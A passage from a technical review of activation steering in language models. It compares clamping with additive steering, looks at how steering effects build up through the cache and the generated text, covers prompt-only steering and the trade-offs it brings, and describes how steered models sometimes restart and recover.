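A clamp adds only what is needed to reach its target. With a target of 3 and r = 0.8, each new token starts at 2.4 and the clamp adds 0.6, whereas adding 3 at every token would make the value settle at 15. This matches the speech experiments, in which addition kept speeding up the voice and the clamp held it at one pace.

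The recurrence is a simplification, because text differs in more than one respect, carry-over changes from sentence to sentence, and no behaviour can grow forever. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation with added random noise to analyse a gate. It assumes that carry-over is below 1, which rules out unlimited growth.

Their equation also predicts that steering any half of the tokens produces half the average shift. But in their experiments, steering about half the tokens produced 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness when the gate selected the tokens well. Some tokens evidently matter more than others, though the emotion classifier's scores may also have been near their maximum.

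A straight-line model also leaves out sudden changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models evidence in the text and the steering vector as each adding to the log-odds of a behaviour, the logarithm of the odds that the model shows it. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of 2%. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability only to 12%. If the text then adds another 4, the probability reaches 88%, compared with 50% without steering. Steering that seems harmless in a short test could therefore have a large effect later.

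### The cost of steering every token

Eshraghi and colleagues varied how many tokens they steered while keeping the vector and its strength fixed. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, steered away from toxic language while answering ordinary requests in up to 256 tokens. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences | Steered answer preferred |
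|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 43.2% |
| A random half | 30.2 | 0.04 | 50.1% |
| The half least aligned with the target | 24.5 | 0.02 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen using recent alignment | 23.9 | 0.01 | 56.2% |

The gate in the last row, CLABS, steers more often when roughly the last five tokens have fallen short of the target. In a separate test with half the tokens steered, it reduced toxicity by 0.24, compared with 0.21 for a version that considered only the current token and 0.12 for steering randomly chosen tokens.

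Steering fewer tokens does less damage, and choosing them well reduces it further. But these results are averages over whole answers, so they don't show whether quality was worse at the end than at the beginning. Herbster and colleagues found that repetition rose over several turns under additive steering, which is more direct evidence that effects build up.

### Separating the cache from the text

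Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested the cache directly. The method aims to shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers by reducing passages of doubt such as "Wait, let me check". It adds a strong vector, equal in length to the activation itself, only at paragraph breaks. On the GSM8K mathematics test, Qwen3 1.7B generated 45.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across the model sizes tested.

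Vitenko cites earlier work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns, and looked for similar build-up within single answers. An earlier version of the steering vector removed 99% to 100% of paragraphs that began with doubt at every position up to the 50th. Among paragraphs 31 to 50, 47% began with doubt without steering, 43% with a random vector of the same length, and none with the steering vector. Repetition didn't increase.

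The count covers only English phrases, and in other tests the model sometimes kept checking in Chinese. The result doesn't show that a single edit lasts for 50 paragraphs, because the method repeats the edit at every break.

The cache test used 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens. Vitenko ran each finished answer through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, and compared the probability of every token. Steering typically made the chosen token 793 times as likely when it came directly after an edit. For all other tokens, the median ratio of steered to unsteered probability was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

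The text was the same in both runs, so any difference on later tokens had to come through the cache, and there was almost no difference. Any lasting effect of the edits on these answers therefore came through the text. This may not hold when someone steers every token, because Vitenko's edits covered only a few percent of tokens and attention to the edited tokens may have been low.

### Steering only the beginning

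If the effect persists mainly through the text already generated, steering briefly at the start may be enough. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem.

Brief steering often kept much of the control that came from steering every token, and it harmed general ability less. It even affected the format of final answers that followed long reasoning. Steering every token was more effective in some cases, and a plain prompt worked well for sentiment, politeness and one of the formats.

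Zhu and Zhu can't tell from these tests whether the effect lasted through the text or through altered internal states. The formatting result is harder to attribute to the text if the early words contained nothing about format. Rerunning the same answers without the edit, as Vitenko did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

They show that a cached edit can, in principle, work like a prompt. For one attention head, with everything else held fixed, they prove that under mild conditions some change to an existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a prompt token. The change alters the existing token's key and value so that its contribution equals that of both tokens combined. The match is exact only for some later tokens, and the error can grow for tokens whose activations are further from theirs. In OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens generally made the match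 worse.

*Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a steering method on this connection. The method intervenes in attention and follows the contributions a prompt makes there.

A single edit must usually be stronger than a repeated one to have the same effect on attention. If steering adds λv to many tokens, Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the matching strength for one of them is

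β = λ × (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the chosen token)

With λ = 0.1, β is 12.8 if attention is spread equally over 128 tokens, but only 0.2 if the chosen token receives half of the attention. Of the strengths tested, this estimate gave the closest match to full steering, but a close match may also reproduce the harm that full steering does.

Researchers have also tried reducing the push over the course of an answer. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) warned that a constant push may be too disruptive late in an answer, when the already steered words have more influence. It tested a push on the first step only and one that declined steadily to zero. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposed a decaying push for multi-step reasoning. In Zhu and Zhu's comparison on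 OLMo 3 7B, decaying and adaptive schedules sometimes gave more control than a short push but did not consistently improve both control and ability.

### Training a vector for the prompt

Bao and colleagues trained some of their concept vectors specifically for a few prompt tokens. The table shows results for ten concepts per model. Each cell gives the best overall score, then the best score for the concept's presence. Both scores are out of 2, and each comes from its own best training settings.

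| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |

Steering the whole prompt made the concept most prominent but gave the lowest overall scores. Steering four tokens gave the best overall scores on all three models, though the concept was weaker on the Gemma models. On the larger AxBench test, vectors applied only to the prompt also beat vectors applied everywhere, by 0.02 to 0.13 points depending on the model and training objective.

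The difference in capability was much larger. Bao and colleagues steered the models while they solved mathematics problems in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Each cell shows accuracy followed by the overall steering score out of 2, for vectors trained to reproduce example answers.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0%, – | 93.0%, – | 97.0%, – |
| Steering everywhere | 10.7%, 0.66 | 8.6%, 0.64 | 6.6%, 0.75 |
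| Steering four prompt tokens | 50.5%, 0.36 | 68.4%, 0.49 | 78.2%, 1.04 |
| Written prompt | 61.0%, 1.03 | 88.6%, 1.33 | 93.4%, 1.47 |

Prompt-only steering preserved far more mathematical ability, but its effect on the Gemma models was weak in these long prompts. Dilution may be part of the reason, since four tokens make up about a fifth of a 20-token prompt but only 0.4% of a 1,000-token one. Qwen didn't show the same weakness, so dilution doesn't fully explain it. A written prompt did better than either kind of steering on both measures.

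Prompt-only steering is also somewhat less resistant to contrary instructions. When the user told the model to avoid the concept, vectors applied everywhere at full strength were the most effective, and written prompts were the least effective.

Bao and colleagues argue that an ordinary steering vector can't simply be moved to the prompt, because prompt vectors work differently from ordinary ones and have different best directions. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results from ordinary difference-of-means vectors. They targeted broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness, which the first few words of an answer can largely determine, whereas many AxBench concepts are narrow and have no natural place in the answer.

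Steering only the answer can also be weaker than steering everything, as Herbster and colleagues found when they left a malicious system prompt unsteered. Bao and colleagues compared steering everything with steering only the prompt. Neither study tested all three options with the same vector.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model sometimes returns to the question while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and added an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and scored each attempt.

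In one answer, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, which still included a stray reference to optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1%. Without steering, the models didn't restart in any of 7,892 answers. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features.

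These rates include only corrections that the model announced and exclude cases where it returned to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues also chose the 70B model's steering layer partly because recovery was clearer there, so other layers may give lower rates.

Instructing the 70B model to stop and get back on track if its answer wandered raised its restart rate to 31.7% and its recovery rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not increase.

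To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model the beginnings of off-topic answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes the restart less likely to succeed.

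The researchers also examined how the model stays on topic after a correction. In 447 cases, they scored the relevance of steered continuations on a 100-point scale. The average was 8.7 with no helpful text before the continuation and 30.4 after on-topic text of matching length from an unsteered answer. The model's own text after its correction averaged 54.5. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from changes inside the model. The comparison may also favour the natural corrections if the researchers selected those cases because the model had recovered.

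### Suppression, and whether a clamp would overcome it

The Eiffel Tower experiment raised the possibility that other features counteract the one being added. The closest evidence comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who identified 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers and switched them off during steering. The recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they switched off random features of similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%, a change within the margin of error.

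This supports a role for the features in restarting, but not in suppressing the added topic. If they suppressed it, removing them should have made first attempts less relevant, but the average first-attempt score rose from 26.3 to 27.4. Suppression might begin only after a restart, which these scores wouldn't detect. About half of the 26 features are more active on off-topic text and the rest are not, but removing either kind reduced recovery.

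Whether a clamp would counter suppression depends on where the suppression happens. A clamp at one layer can respond only to changes that reach that layer, and on later tokens those changes come through the text already written. If the off-topic direction has a projection of 3 while the model is writing about body positions and −2 once it has returned to probability, adding 6 gives 9 and then 4, whereas a clamp at 6 gives 6 both times. The clamp would add only 3 during the digression but 8 after the correction, so it might make recovery less likely to last than a constant shift of 6 would.

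Countering suppression in the layers above the edit would require clamps at those layers too. McKenzie and colleagues tested only addition, so these predictions about clamps are untested.
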